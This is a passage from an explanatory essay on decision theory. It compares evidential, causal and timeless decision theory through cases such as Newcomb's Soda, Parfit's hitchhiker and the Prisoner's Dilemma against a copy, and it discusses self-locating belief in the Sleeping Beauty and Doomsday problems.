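| Self-sampling, minimal class | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Elga gives the answers in the top row, and Lewis gives those in the second. Philosophers who give the answers in the bottom row are called "double halfers".

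All three rules face problems in other cases. Bostrom objects to the self-indication assumption with the case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories left. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies that it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. It is hard to believe that she could know this without the experiment.

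The wide reference class leads to the Doomsday argument. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, the two are equally likely at first, and you are roughly the 100 billionth. One person has your birth rank in either case, so the factors are 1 in 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion. You should then be 99.9% sure of the smaller total, and so of an early end for humanity. With the self-indication assumption, n is 1 in both worlds, so the probabilities stay equal. Bostrom reports that people first introduced the assumption to block this argument.

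With the minimal class, the probabilities also stay equal, but this class can make it too hard to learn from evidence. Suppose that on one theory nearly everyone who measures a quantity gets a reading of 10, while on another only one person in a million does, because of a faulty instrument. If the universe is big enough, somebody gets a reading of 10 on either theory, so with the minimal class your own reading of 10 does not favour the first theory. With the wide class, it favours the first theory by about a million to one, which seems right. Bostrom's 2002 chapter *Observation Selection Theory Applied* proposes judging such inferences by how much they assume about the reference class, and counts those that assume least as the most rigorous. The inference from the readings does well by that test, since many different classes would support it.

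### Whether equal centres deserve equal probability

Elga's argument used a principle of indifference, which says that you should give two centres in the same world equal probability if you can't tell them apart. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) he applied the principle to Dr. Evil, a villain who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original. An agent who suspects that she is a predictor's simulation of herself is in much the same position.

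Principles of indifference have a bad reputation because their answers can depend on how you list the possibilities. If you divide your confidence equally, the probability of rolling a one with a die is 1/6 if you list the six faces, but 1/2 if you list only "one" and "not one". Builes avoids this problem by applying indifference only between centred worlds that belong to the same possible world. These are already as specific as they can be, so they cannot be divided further. Nor can one centred world be a simpler or better theory than another, because both describe the same possible world and somebody occupies each centre.

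He also argues that favouring one centre has the strange result that the two duplicates disagree about which of them is which. Suppose one of them will soon be tortured and you think you are probably the other one. Your duplicate has the same evidence and reasons the same way, so she thinks she is probably safe and you are the one in danger. You would not disagree if you both gave the two centres equal probability.

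Brian Weatherson had objected that Elga's version of the principle fails for infinitely many duplicates in numbered rooms. If every room gets the same positive probability, the probabilities add up to more than 1, but if every room gets 0, they appear to add up to 0. Builes would rather give up the assumption that infinitely many probabilities must add up in this way, though he also offers a version of the principle restricted to finite cases. Weatherson also suggested that you needn't have a precise probability for being in either of two rooms. Builes replies that the only range that isn't arbitrary runs from 0 to 1, and that on the usual account, having that range would make you no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that you were in room 1.

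Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, doubts that there is any right answer. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, the possible times belong to different possible worlds, and you can use facts about how long people sleep to estimate it. Dr. Evil's two possibilities, by contrast, belong to the same world. No physical process dropped him into one body rather than the other, so there is no fact for his probabilities to match.

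She also argues that bets cannot settle the matter. Suppose that scientists make five copies of you, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and feed each copy in proportion to its number while it sleeps for a year. On waking, each copy bets on its own number before it can find out how big it is. If you care equally about all five, they should bet on 1, which wins for two of them. If you care about them in proportion to their mass, they should bet on 10, provided that the copy numbered 10 has more than twice the mass of a copy numbered 1. Adlam concludes that the "probabilities" in these bets only reflect how much you care about each copy. With an ordinary coin, by contrast, even after you have decided what you care about, you can still learn something about how often it lands heads.

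Adlam's argument about bets is convincing, but it doesn't answer Builes's point about the two duplicates who each think the other is in danger, because that point isn't about bets. She allows that there may be a correct way to divide confidence among whole worlds, and thinks that only the division within each world is arbitrary. If she is right, Beauty has no reason to favour tails merely because the tails world contains an extra waking, so Adlam sides with the double halfers.

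The dispute does not affect the case of the two duplicates with buttons. If their choices are sure to match and an agent gives probability c to being in room 1, pressing is worth 4c + 4(1 − c), which is 4 whatever c is. Her probabilities for the two rooms would matter if she cared which duplicate benefited, or if one duplicate's choice were stronger evidence about the other's than the reverse.

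## Why Yudkowsky wanted a third theory, 2009 to 2010

Yudkowsky thought both CDT and EDT needed replacing, whereas evidentialists who appeal to self-knowledge or to centred worlds are trying to get better answers out of EDT. In his 2010 paper, he lists complaints about both theories before introducing his own, and he claims in the abstract that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems if they could. Several of the complaints apply only to CDT, so they give an evidentialist no reason to change her mind.

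### Agents who would bind themselves

Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that a predictor will study her on Tuesday and offer her the two boxes on Wednesday. On Monday she can still affect what goes into box B. If she signs a contract that fines her heavily for taking both boxes, the predictor will see that she is going to take only box B. With a 90% accurate predictor, she can expect $900,000 if she is bound and $101,000 if she isn't, so she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the contract. By Wednesday box B is already full or empty, so she will wish she were free of the contract and would pay up to $1,000 for an unexpected chance to take both boxes.

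Her plan and her later choice conflict even though she has learned nothing surprising in between, which is called dynamic inconsistency. A causal theorist can correctly reply that the theory doesn't contradict itself, because the two decisions are different: signing the contract on Monday helps cause the million, and nothing she does on Wednesday can. But an agent who would take one box on Wednesday anyway doesn't need a contract, and she also gets the million from a predictor she hadn't heard about in advance.

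An evidential agent takes one box on Wednesday and would have chosen the same on Monday. To make a similar complaint about EDT, Yudkowsky needed a case in which the evidence an act provides appears only after the time for making commitments has passed, and he called this case Newcomb's Soda.

You are about to take part in a double-blind trial of two sodas. A pseudo-random procedure gives half the subjects Chocolate Soda and the other half Vanilla Soda. After drinking, you enter a room with chocolate and vanilla ice cream and must eat one. Chocolate Soda produces a strong subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda produces one for vanilla. You can't detect the desire by introspection. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000 after the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000.

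| | You drank Chocolate Soda | You drank Vanilla Soda |
|---|---|---|
| Eat chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Eat vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The experimenters tell you that 90% of earlier subjects who ate chocolate had drunk Chocolate Soda, and that 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda. The payoffs and the percentages are those of Newcomb's problem, and if you apply the percentages to yourself, so are the evidential values:

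V(chocolate) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(vanilla) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

The evidential agent eats chocolate. The causal agent keeps the probability of Chocolate Soda at 0.5 whatever she eats, so she values chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000.

Suppose the evidential agent commits herself to a flavour before she drinks anything. Her commitment can't be a symptom of the soda, and it doesn't affect which soda she is assigned. She therefore uses the causal agent's figures, $500,000 and $501,000, and binds herself to vanilla. If she can't bind herself, she will drink the soda and eat the chocolate, even though she could see beforehand that this would cost her $1,000. The problem has the same structure as the gum case, except that the hidden cause lies in the near future instead of at birth, so the agent can disagree in advance with her later self.

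Yudkowsky also informally polled four friends about his cases. Four answers can't show what people in general would choose, so the soda case has to be judged as an argument.

The causal agent would pay up to $799,000 for her contract, while the evidential agent would pay at most $1,000 for hers. The causal agent's trouble also requires only a good predictor, whereas the evidential agent's depends on a soda that can influence her choice without her noticing and on statistics that apply to her.

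### Whether the soda can sway a careful reasoner

If an agent works out the value of each flavour and eats whichever has the higher value, the soda can change what she eats by changing her values, by changing her reasoning, or by making her reach for a tub she didn't choose.

A change in her values would have to show up in her calculation. If the soda has made the taste of chocolate worth an extra $500 to her, she can see that $500 among the numbers she is adding and infer that she drank Chocolate Soda. Chocolate is then worth $1,000,500 and vanilla $1,001,000, so she eats vanilla. This is the tickle defence again, with an entry in a sum in place of a craving. The word "subconscious" in the story is meant to block this defence, but a desire that never enters the calculation can't affect its result.

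Yudkowsky had himself relied on this kind of self-knowledge a year earlier, in his 2009 essay *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. He used the tickle defence to explain why a timeless agent smokes in the cigarette version of the gum case. The agent takes the starting state of her own computation as known, including her utility function, which lists what she values and how much. He credited the idea to Eells and added that an agent who can't observe her own utility function falls outside TDT as he had formulated it.

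That remark makes the soda case awkward to use against EDT. If the agent can see the desire, an evidential agent eats vanilla, as a timeless agent does. If she can't, the version of TDT that Yudkowsky described in 2009 doesn't cover the case, so it doesn't yet show TDT succeeding where EDT fails. One could extend TDT to agents with hidden desires, but the extension would need its own defence.

The soda might instead affect how people reason, a possibility that Eells had set aside. Perhaps Chocolate Soda makes evidential arguments seem compelling and Vanilla Soda does the same for causal ones. Eating chocolate on evidential grounds would then be evidence of a million dollars. But an agent who was already an evidentialist last week knows that the soda didn't make her one. If she applies the same rule to the same figures as she would have without the drink, she would have made the same choice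 after either soda. Her choice would be evidence only if she couldn't tell whether her reasoning had just changed.

Slips are harder for EDT to handle. Suppose the agent decides on vanilla, but 2% of those who drink Chocolate Soda find their hand going to the chocolate anyway, and nobody who drinks Vanilla Soda does. Then everyone who eats chocolate has drunk Chocolate Soda, but only 0.49/0.99, or 49.5%, of those who eat vanilla have. If the agent uses these figures for her own act, chocolate is worth $1,000,000 and vanilla about $496,000, so she will want to eat chocolate on purpose. But the figure for chocolate comes from people who ate it involuntarily, so an agent who can tell a deliberate movement from an involuntary one shouldn't apply it to a deliberate one. If she can't tell the two apart, EDT can't avoid the conclusion this way, as with van Fraassen's two prisoners.

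The other assumption is that the 90% figure applies to a subject who deliberates. It could be accurate for the study as a whole and still be wrong for her. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 earlier subjects chose by calculating, and all 20 ate vanilla, while the rest usually followed their cravings.

| | Chocolate Soda, ate chocolate | Chocolate Soda, ate vanilla | Vanilla Soda, ate chocolate | Vanilla Soda, ate vanilla |
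|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Followed cravings | 450 | 40 | 50 | 440 |
| All subjects | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |

In the bottom row, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk Chocolate Soda and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda, as the experimenters report. Among the people who calculated, half of those who ate vanilla had drunk Chocolate Soda and half had drunk Vanilla Soda. An agent who knows that she is calculating should use the top row if she has it. If she has only the bottom row, she should at least doubt that it describes her.

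Later in the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky also observes that if everybody reasoned about the gum in the same way, the statistics linking gum to the gene would disappear, because carriers and non-carriers would either all chew or all abstain.

The forum essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* defends eating the chocolate. It argues that the tickle defence doesn't apply to the standard medical version of the gene case, and yields only trivial conclusions where it does apply. On this view, evidential reasoning wins with the soda for the same reason as with the predictor, and it feels wrong only because people intuitively focus on the $1,000 that the subject can still change. A commenter replied with the argument from uniform reasoners. If EDT recommends chocolate, then all evidential agents eat chocolate, and half of them have drunk each soda. Someone who knows she is an evidential agent therefore learns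 nothing about which soda she drank from eating chocolate, so she might as well eat vanilla and collect the $1,000.

The reader's argument doesn't specify a probability it needs. If every evidential agent eats chocolate, none eats vanilla, so the probability that an evidential agent who eats vanilla drank Chocolate Soda is zero divided by zero. If rare departures from the rule are unrelated to the soda, the missing probability is 0.5 and vanilla is worth $1,000 more than chocolate. The recommendation then switches to vanilla and stays there, because when everyone eats vanilla, the same reasoning still gives an expected $501,000 for vanilla and $500,000 for chocolate. If departures happen only when Vanilla Soda causes them, the missing probability is 0 and the agent keeps eating chocolate.

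A defender of the soda case can insist, without contradiction, that the 90% figure holds among careful calculators too. An evidential agent then eats chocolate but would have committed beforehand to vanilla, so Yudkowsky's complaint still applies. But the defender would have to explain how a randomly assigned drink so strongly influences people who apply a fixed rule to figures they can see, and the story includes no explanation. A predictor doesn't raise this difficulty, because her forecast follows the agent's reasoning and doesn't have to influence it. The case against EDT from precommitment is therefore much weaker than the case against CDT.

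### Agents who would rewrite themselves

An agent who can bind herself on one occasion might do better to change how she decides permanently. Yudkowsky calls a way of deciding reflectively consistent if an agent who has it would not wish to replace it. He also wants decisions to be time-invariant, meaning that an agent should make the same choice in advance as at the last moment if she learns nothing relevant in between.

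A causal agent who expects to meet predictors is not reflectively consistent, and she would rewrite herself into a peculiar kind of agent if she could. In his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky imagines that she can do this at 7 a.m. She asks which changes would cause good results. Becoming a one-boxer will cause predictors who study her after seven to fill their boxes, so she adopts one-boxing for them. It cannot affect a predictor who studied her before seven, so she still takes both boxes from that predictor. If two predictors with identical pairs of boxes and identical records come to her at noon, she takes both boxes from the predictor who studied her at 6:59 but only one from the predictor who studied her at 7:01.

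After making this change, she doesn't want to make another. Her new way of deciding is reflectively consistent, although it treats two identical offers differently because of a two-minute difference in the past. Yudkowsky raised the example in reply to Gary Drescher, who had suggested making reflection part of the decision theory itself. In Drescher's "metacircular" proposal, an agent chooses which facts to leave out when she works out what would follow from each act. She makes whichever choice would lead to the best outcome, and repeats this until the choice no longer changes. Yudkowsky objected that the result depends on the theory the agent uses to judge "best" in the first round. An agent who starts with CDT ends with the 7 a.m. rule. He therefore treated reflective consistency as a test for a theory, at least until somebody could show that the procedure had only one stopping point.

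An evidential agent who asks at seven what to become gets a different result, because she counts evidence about the past. Deciding to keep one-boxing is evidence that even the 6:59 predictor foresaw one-boxing, so she keeps one-boxing for both predictors and has nothing to rewrite. The sodas would give her a reason to change, provided that they can sway her and that the statistics apply. She would switch to vanilla for any soda she has yet to drink, because a change made beforehand can't be a symptom of it, but she would keep to chocolate for a soda she drank at 6:59. Reflective consistency therefore counts against CDT outright, but here it counts against EDT only if those two doubtful conditions hold.

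No decision procedure could pass the test in every problem that someone might invent, and Yudkowsky uses a case called the Alphabetical Box to show where the test stops being reasonable. The box pays only agents who pick among their options by alphabetical order. An agent who makes the same choice for any other reason gets nothing. Every causal, evidential and timeless agent who expected this problem would want to become an alphabetical chooser. That doesn't make choosing alphabetically rational, since someone could just as well invent a problem that pays everyone except alphabetical choosers. We therefore need to limit the problems by which we judge theories.

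### Problems that pay only for decisions

Yudkowsky draws a line between rewarding an agent for her decision and rewarding her for how she reaches it. In a decision-determined problem, the payoffs depend on the agent only through which decisions she makes. The Alphabetical Box is not decision-determined, because two agents who decide alike can receive different amounts. Newcomb's problem is, because the predictor fills box B for anyone she expects to take one box, whether that person follows EDT, TDT, or a superstition about opaque boxes.

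Two-boxers often complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky's distinction lets him answer that the predictor pays for a decision open to everybody, regardless of how they reach it. This answer is incomplete, because a causal theorist can reply that once the predictor has gone, the agent can't give herself the advantage of having been predicted to take one box, and that a rational agent makes the best of whatever situation she is in.

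Yudkowsky imagines an ideal agent, Gloria, who gets the best result any agent could get in a decision-determined problem. Her pattern of decisions always has the highest expected utility, given how the problem rewards such patterns. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, agents who decide on one box average $900,000 and agents who decide on both average $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. A causal agent takes both and averages less. He treats the probability that the opaque box is full as fixed, so his calculation can match Gloria's only when nothing besides his physical act depends on his decision.

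But $900,000 and $101,000 are also the evidential values, and this is no coincidence. Write d for the agent's decision, and x for everything else about her, such as her genes, her upbringing and the theory she reasons by. Let M(o | d) be the chance, under the rules of the problem, that an agent who decides d gets outcome o. Gloria chooses the d that maximises:

G(d) = Σ M(o | d) × u(o)

An evidential agent conditions on her decision, and doing so may change her opinion about x as well:

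V(d) = Σ Σ P(x | d) × P(o | d, x) × u(o)

The two sums run over all outcomes and over all the ways she might be. Because the problem is decision-determined, x makes no difference to the outcome once d is given, and an agent who knows the rules knows this. So P(o | d, x) is just M(o | d). The probabilities P(x | d) add up to 1 and drop out, leaving:

V(d) = Σ M(o | d) × u(o) = G(d)

She may learn a great deal about her genes or her past from her decision, but her payoff doesn't depend on either. She makes the same choice as Gloria, for the same reason.

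The proof assumes that the agent knows how the problem works and is not yet certain what she will decide, since certainty would leave some of the conditional probabilities undefined. If the payoffs depend on what she would do in several circumstances, d must stand for her whole plan, because a single act reveals only part of it. She also must not have observed anything that depends on her decision, because that would change P(o | d) for her but not M(o | d).

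Where these conditions hold, the argument from Gloria gives an evidentialist no reason to prefer TDT. It is an argument against CDT, and a good one if decision theories should be judged by the results agents can expect. The gum case falls outside the argument because the gene harms its carriers directly, whatever they decide. So does the soda case at the moment of eating, because the million then depends on what the subject has already drunk. If Gloria chooses her flavour before she drinks, she picks vanilla, but so does an evidential agent who decides at that time.

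### Parfit's hitchhiker

The condition about observations fails in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. He is selfish, and he will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $100 once you are there. You have no money on you and no way to make a binding agreement, but he is very good at reading people. In his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky casts either Omega, a superhuman predictor, or Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions, as the driver. You are selfish too, and nothing you do in the city will have further consequences for you, so neither gratitude nor reputation gives you a reason to pay. Do you pay when you arrive?

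Count your life as worth $1,000,000 and suppose that the driver judges correctly 99% of the time. For somebody still in the desert, the two ways of being compare as follows:

Someone who would pay: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 100) = 989,901

Someone who wouldn't: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The problem is decision-determined, and Gloria pays. But once an agent is in the city, she is alive whatever she does next, so paying leaves her with $999,900 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000. The causal agent refuses because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. The evidential agent also refuses. Among travellers in general, paying is excellent evidence of having been rescued, but she can see the city around her, so paying can't make her any surer of it. If she refuses, she learns only that the driver has made one of his rare mistakes, in her favour. A driver who predicts well foresees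 both refusals and rescues neither agent.

This is the first complaint that counts fully against both theories without relying on the soda example. In the desert, each agent would give nearly everything she had for a way to bind herself to pay, but on arrival she would want to be released. An evidential agent who could rewrite herself before such journeys would become someone who pays. She might escape the problem if she suspected that the city around her was only part of the driver's forecast, but in the story she is sure that it isn't.

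According to Yudkowsky, a timeless agent pays. She reasons that if she had decided not to pay, the driver would have left her in the desert. When she considers a different decision, she recalculates everything that depends on it, including things she has already seen. She doesn't need to have made a promise, or to have known at the time that the driver was studying her. It is enough that he was predicting her decision rather than guessing, and she can learn this afterwards.

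Many people will find this a strange reason to hand over $100. The agent knows that she isn't in the desert, yet she bases her choice on the value of an outcome that she can see didn't happen. A critic may say that she is being asked to pay for a benefit that she already has and that nobody can now take away. Defenders of paying reply that people who accept the critic's advice rarely reach the city. The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million.

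It is also unclear how much TDT's success here depends on its timeless part. The agent pays in the city because she doesn't let her observation of the city remove the outcome in which she dies. An evidential agent could do the same and still use conditional probabilities. If she chose her plan with the probabilities she had in the desert and then kept to it, she would compare 989,901 with 10,000 and pay. So the hitchhiker is a good argument against EDT for agents who choose each act using everything they have observed, but not yet an argument for replacing conditioning with an intervention on one's own computation.

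### Paying to remain ignorant

Free information is normally worth having, because you can ignore it if it doesn't help. Yudkowsky points out that a causal agent facing a predictor will sometimes pay to avoid learning when the predictor moves.

Suppose the agent must register her choice of boxes at 2 p.m. and can't change it afterwards. A coin toss decides whether the predictor fills box B at 1 p.m., based on a forecast of the choice, or at 3 p.m., after looking it up. For simplicity, assume the predictor's forecasts are perfect. At noon, someone offers to tell the agent, just before 2 p.m., how the coin landed.

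If she doesn't know the time, she thinks there is an even chance that her choice will cause the contents of the box. Let r be her probability that a box filled at one o'clock has the million in it:

U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × r × 1,000,000 = 500,000 + 500,000r

U(two boxes) = 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (r × 1,000,000 + 1,000) = 1,000 + 500,000r

If the agent doesn't know when the predictor moves, she takes one box, whatever r is. The predictor either foresees this or looks it up, and she gets $1,000,000. If she knows the time, she also gets $1,000,000 when the predictor moves at three. But when she hears that the predictor has already moved, she takes both boxes, which the predictor has also foreseen, and she gets $1,000. Her average payoff if she is told the time is therefore $500,500, so at noon she should be willing to pay up to $499,500 not to be told.

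Avoiding information isn't always a mistake. Someone who can't be reached by telephone can't be threatened that way, and may be safer for it. The causal agent's case is odd because nobody is threatening her. She is paying to protect herself from the choice she would make at two o'clock by following her own theory. An evidential agent takes one box whichever time she hears, so the news is worth nothing to her and she won't pay to avoid it. Yudkowsky presents this as another complaint against CDT alone.

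Evidential agents do pay for ignorance in other cases, however. In Schwarz's exercise, the evidential agent pays the predictor not to show her what is in box B. She would also pay for ignorance as the hitchhiker. Suppose the driver blindfolds her, so that she has to decide whether to authorise the $100 without knowing whether she has reached the city or is still in the desert, and the payment goes through only if she has arrived. Authorising it is now strong evidence that she is safe. It is worth 989,901 to her and refusing is worth 10,000, so she authorises it, and the driver, who foresees this, almost certainly picks her up. Without the blindfold she would refuse. An evidential agent who knew this in advance would therefore pay a large sum to be blindfolded. A causal agent would gain nothing from the blindfold, because she assigns some fixed probability to having arrived and refuses to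 pay the $100 whatever that probability is.

Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, since other theories, including TDT's successor functional decision theory, also recommend taking one box there. Their point fits the cases above, where the evidential agent gets into trouble when she is about to see something that depends on her own decision, such as the contents of the box or the streets of the city. A timeless agent doesn't need the blindfold, because she pays even when she can see the streets.

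## How timeless decision theory computes a choice, 2009 to 2010

A timeless agent pays the driver in the city because she thinks his decision to pick her up depended on her decision to pay. To turn this idea into a calculation, Yudkowsky made two additions to Pearl's causal diagrams, which cannot represent facts that somebody could work out but hasn't. He described the additions in two forum essays in 2009 and at greater length in his 2010 paper.

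### Two distant calculators

In a causal diagram, two variables can be correlated only if one affects the other or something else affects both. If neither affects the other and you know everything that affects both, learning one gives you no more information about the other. Suppose somebody rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one slip to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. A person at each place rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number on the slip must be at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. But if you already know the number on the slips, learning the sum in Mongolia gives you no more information about the sum on Neptune.

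Yudkowsky then replaces the dice with two calculators, both set to multiply 678 by 987. You inspect them transistor by transistor and are satisfied that they will work. You don't do the multiplication, but a trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, which you think are equally likely. You now know everything physical that could link the two displays. The rule for causal diagrams implies that the displays should be independent for you, as the two sums were once you had read the slip, but they obviously aren't.

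| | If the displays were independent | What you should believe |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| Both show 669,168 | 25% | 50% |
| They show different numbers | 50% | 0% |

Each display has a 50% chance of showing 669,186 in both columns. The columns differ only in how the displays are related, and a person who used the wrong one would bet badly. On the independent figures, a bet that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 is worth $25. But you know it can't win, and Yudkowsky remarks that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it. On the same figures, a bet that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168 is worth about $1.58, but it can't lose, so you should happily pay $2 for it.

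Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about a computation, by which he means a procedure with fixed inputs, which therefore has only one result, unlike multiplication in general. You can't observe the node directly, but you can learn its value by doing the multiplication or by looking at something that depends on it, such as a third calculator on your desk.

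Evidence passes through such a node much as it passes through an ordinary common cause. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines three slightly unreliable calculators computing 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and the other shows 56,086, you conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and that one machine made an error.

Yudkowsky holds that probability measures what a person doesn't know, so a person can give the product a probability of 50% even though it is a fixed number. Some statisticians would object to this, but he replies that a die roll already written down in a sealed envelope is fixed too. People also have to act on such uncertainty. For example, a gunman might let you choose between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. You should choose the first, because a 50% chance of being shot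 is better than 15 in 16, even though the product is in fact 669,186.

The arrows from the new node represent only that uncertainty about arithmetic spreads through your beliefs in the same pattern as uncertainty about a cause. He doesn't claim that arithmetic exerts a force on calculators. Someone who instantly saw every consequence of what she knew wouldn't need the node, because she would never be uncertain about the result of a multiplication.

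### The decision as an output

Yudkowsky also puts the agent's decision into the diagram as the output of the computation that produces it. He points out that decisions have causes like everything else, and that medical researchers already allow for this. They toss coins to assign patients to treatments because their own choices might depend on something about the patients.

His example is Andy, an "uploaded" human, whose brain and surroundings run as an exactly repeatable program on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy. They put the copy through Newcomb's problem, and they fill box B if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice, after hearing the same recording as the copy, which announces that box B is already either full or empty. The diagram has these arrows:

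| Node | Arrows into it |
|---|---|
| Andy's state at 7 a.m. | none |
| Output of Andy's computation | none |
| The copy's choice | from Andy's state at 7 a.m. and from the output |
| Andy's choice at 8 a.m. | from Andy's state at 7 a.m. and from the output |
| Contents of box B | from the copy's choice |

An observer could inspect Andy completely at 7 a.m. and still not know what he will decide. But she would expect him and the copy to make the same choice, just as she would expect the two calculators to agree, so her diagram needs the output node. If she is 60% sure that the computation outputs "one box", she should be 60% sure that box B holds the million. Andy can use the same diagram to think about himself.

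Yudkowsky argues that a causal theorist doesn't do this. In his example, a causal theorist named Bob has watched the predictor play a thousand games. Whenever another player takes one box, Bob correctly expects it to be full. When his own turn comes, he treats his choice as independent of its causes and concludes that the box will be empty whatever he does. In Andy's case, the same reasoning means imagining that two faithful runs of one computation give different outputs, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 equals one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

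Bob can reply that although his choice is evidence about the box, as other people's choices are, a decision should depend on what he can bring about. Yudkowsky admits that timeless agents also imagine impossible things. A deterministic computation has only one possible output, so when an agent considers several options, all but one are impossible. His defence is that the agent doesn't yet know which ones. Until Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, mathematicians could sensibly reason about what would follow if it were false. Bob, however, can already see that his supposition is inconsistent when he makes it.

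The calculator example is a good reason to include the node, but it doesn't show that an agent should choose by pretending to set the node's value. Yudkowsky himself says that someone can use his diagrams to form beliefs without accepting his rule for decisions.

### The procedure and its formula

The 2010 paper describes the rule only informally. Yudkowsky put off the formal version because he wanted to add some steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, and the paper ends before he gets to them. The 2009 essays are more explicit. The agent proceeds as follows:

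1. She draws a causal diagram of her situation, with nodes for the unknown results of computations. One of these nodes is the output of the computation she is now running to make her decision.
2. She conditions on the known starting state of that computation, including what she values. This screens off whatever made her the way she is.
3. For each act open to her, she intervenes to set the output node to that act. She then recalculates everything downstream, including other runs of the computation and any of their effects that she has already seen.
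4. She works out the expected utility in each case and chooses the act for which it is highest.

In the notation used for the older theories, timeless value is:

T(a) = Σ P(o | do(C = a), s) × u(o)

C is the output of the agent's computation, and s is what she knows about the computation's starting state and about anything else that doesn't depend on C. The causal formula has the same structure, but the agent intervenes on her physical act, so only the effects of that act can vary. In the timeless formula, the predictor's forecast can also vary, because it depends on C.

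The formula refers to itself, since C is the output of the calculation it defines. Gary Drescher had described how this could go wrong, and *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* takes up his example. An agent has seven options, each worth as many points as its number. She works out that option 7 is worth 7. She then reasons that she always picks the best option, so if she picked option 6, it would have to be worth at least 7. The inference is valid, but she knows that option 6 is worth 6. Intervening blocks this inference, because when she sets her output to option 6, she cuts it off from the comparison that would normally produce it, so she draws no conclusion about which option is better.

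### Newcomb's problem and the gum

If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, setting the output to "one box" means that the copy takes one box too, and the million is there. Setting it to "two boxes" leaves box B empty:

T(one box) = 1,000,000

T(two boxes) = 1,000

The predictor may be less thorough. Suppose there is a chance g that her forecast follows the agent's computation, and that otherwise she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box. Then:

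T(one box) = g × 1,000,000 + (1 − g) × 500,000

T(two boxes) = (1 − g) × 500,000 + 1,000

Taking one box is worth more than taking both whenever g is above 0.001. If g is 0.8, the predictor is right 90% of the time, so taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, the same values as for the evidential agent.

Yudkowsky adds a third button to show how a causal agent can lose money. The predictor has filled box B in 63 games out of 100. The new button takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that box B is full, which returns $500 if it is. A causal agent who assigns a probability of 0.63 to box B being full expects to gain 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215 from the bet, so he presses the button. The predictor has foreseen that he would take both boxes and has left box B empty, so the agent leaves with $900. A timeless agent values the third button at $900 before she presses anything.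 The causal agent can avoid the bet by first working out that he will take both boxes, but then he has to know his decision before he can calculate properly. An evidential agent declines the bet without having to work out her decision first.

The gum case requires more setup because nobody in it predicts or copies anyone else. In 2009 Yudkowsky relied on step 2, which amounts to the tickle defence.

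In the 2010 paper he draws a diagram instead. Since gum would no longer be a sign of the gene if everybody reasoned alike, he imagines a population in which people without the gene are naive evidential reasoners, who avoid gum. Carriers, such as a man called Louie, run a different computation, whose output is to chew. The diagram has an arrow from the gene to each person's choice, because the gene determines which computation that person runs, but no arrow from the gene to the output of either computation. Similarly, a factory can build a machine that calculates 678 × 987 or one that calculates 123 × 456, but it can't change the answer to either calculation.

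When Louie sets his output to "avoid gum", the probability p that he has the gene therefore does not change. Chewing lowers his chance of death by 0.10p + 0.03(1 − p), which is positive for every p, so he chews. He also reasons that if his computation had output "avoid gum", all the other carriers would have avoided it too. Avoiding gum would then not have indicated good health, and more of them would have died.

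TDT sensibly recommends chewing gum here, but the comparison with EDT is not quite fair. As Yudkowsky says, the people who avoid gum in this story are evidential reasoners who ignore what they know about themselves. If Louie knows which computation he is running, he already knows that he has the gene. An evidential reasoner with the same knowledge would also chew, because the death rate is 89% with gum and 99% without it.

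### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The abstract of the 2010 paper promises that timeless agents can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once. The paper never works this out, but the calculation is short. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* supplied these payoffs, with yours first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
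| You defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you one more point whatever the other player does. A causal agent who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q values cooperating at 5q and defecting at 5q + 1, so he defects. Two causal agents get 1 point each. If a timeless agent plays against an exact copy of herself, both choices are downstream of one output:

T(cooperate) = 5

T(defect) = 1

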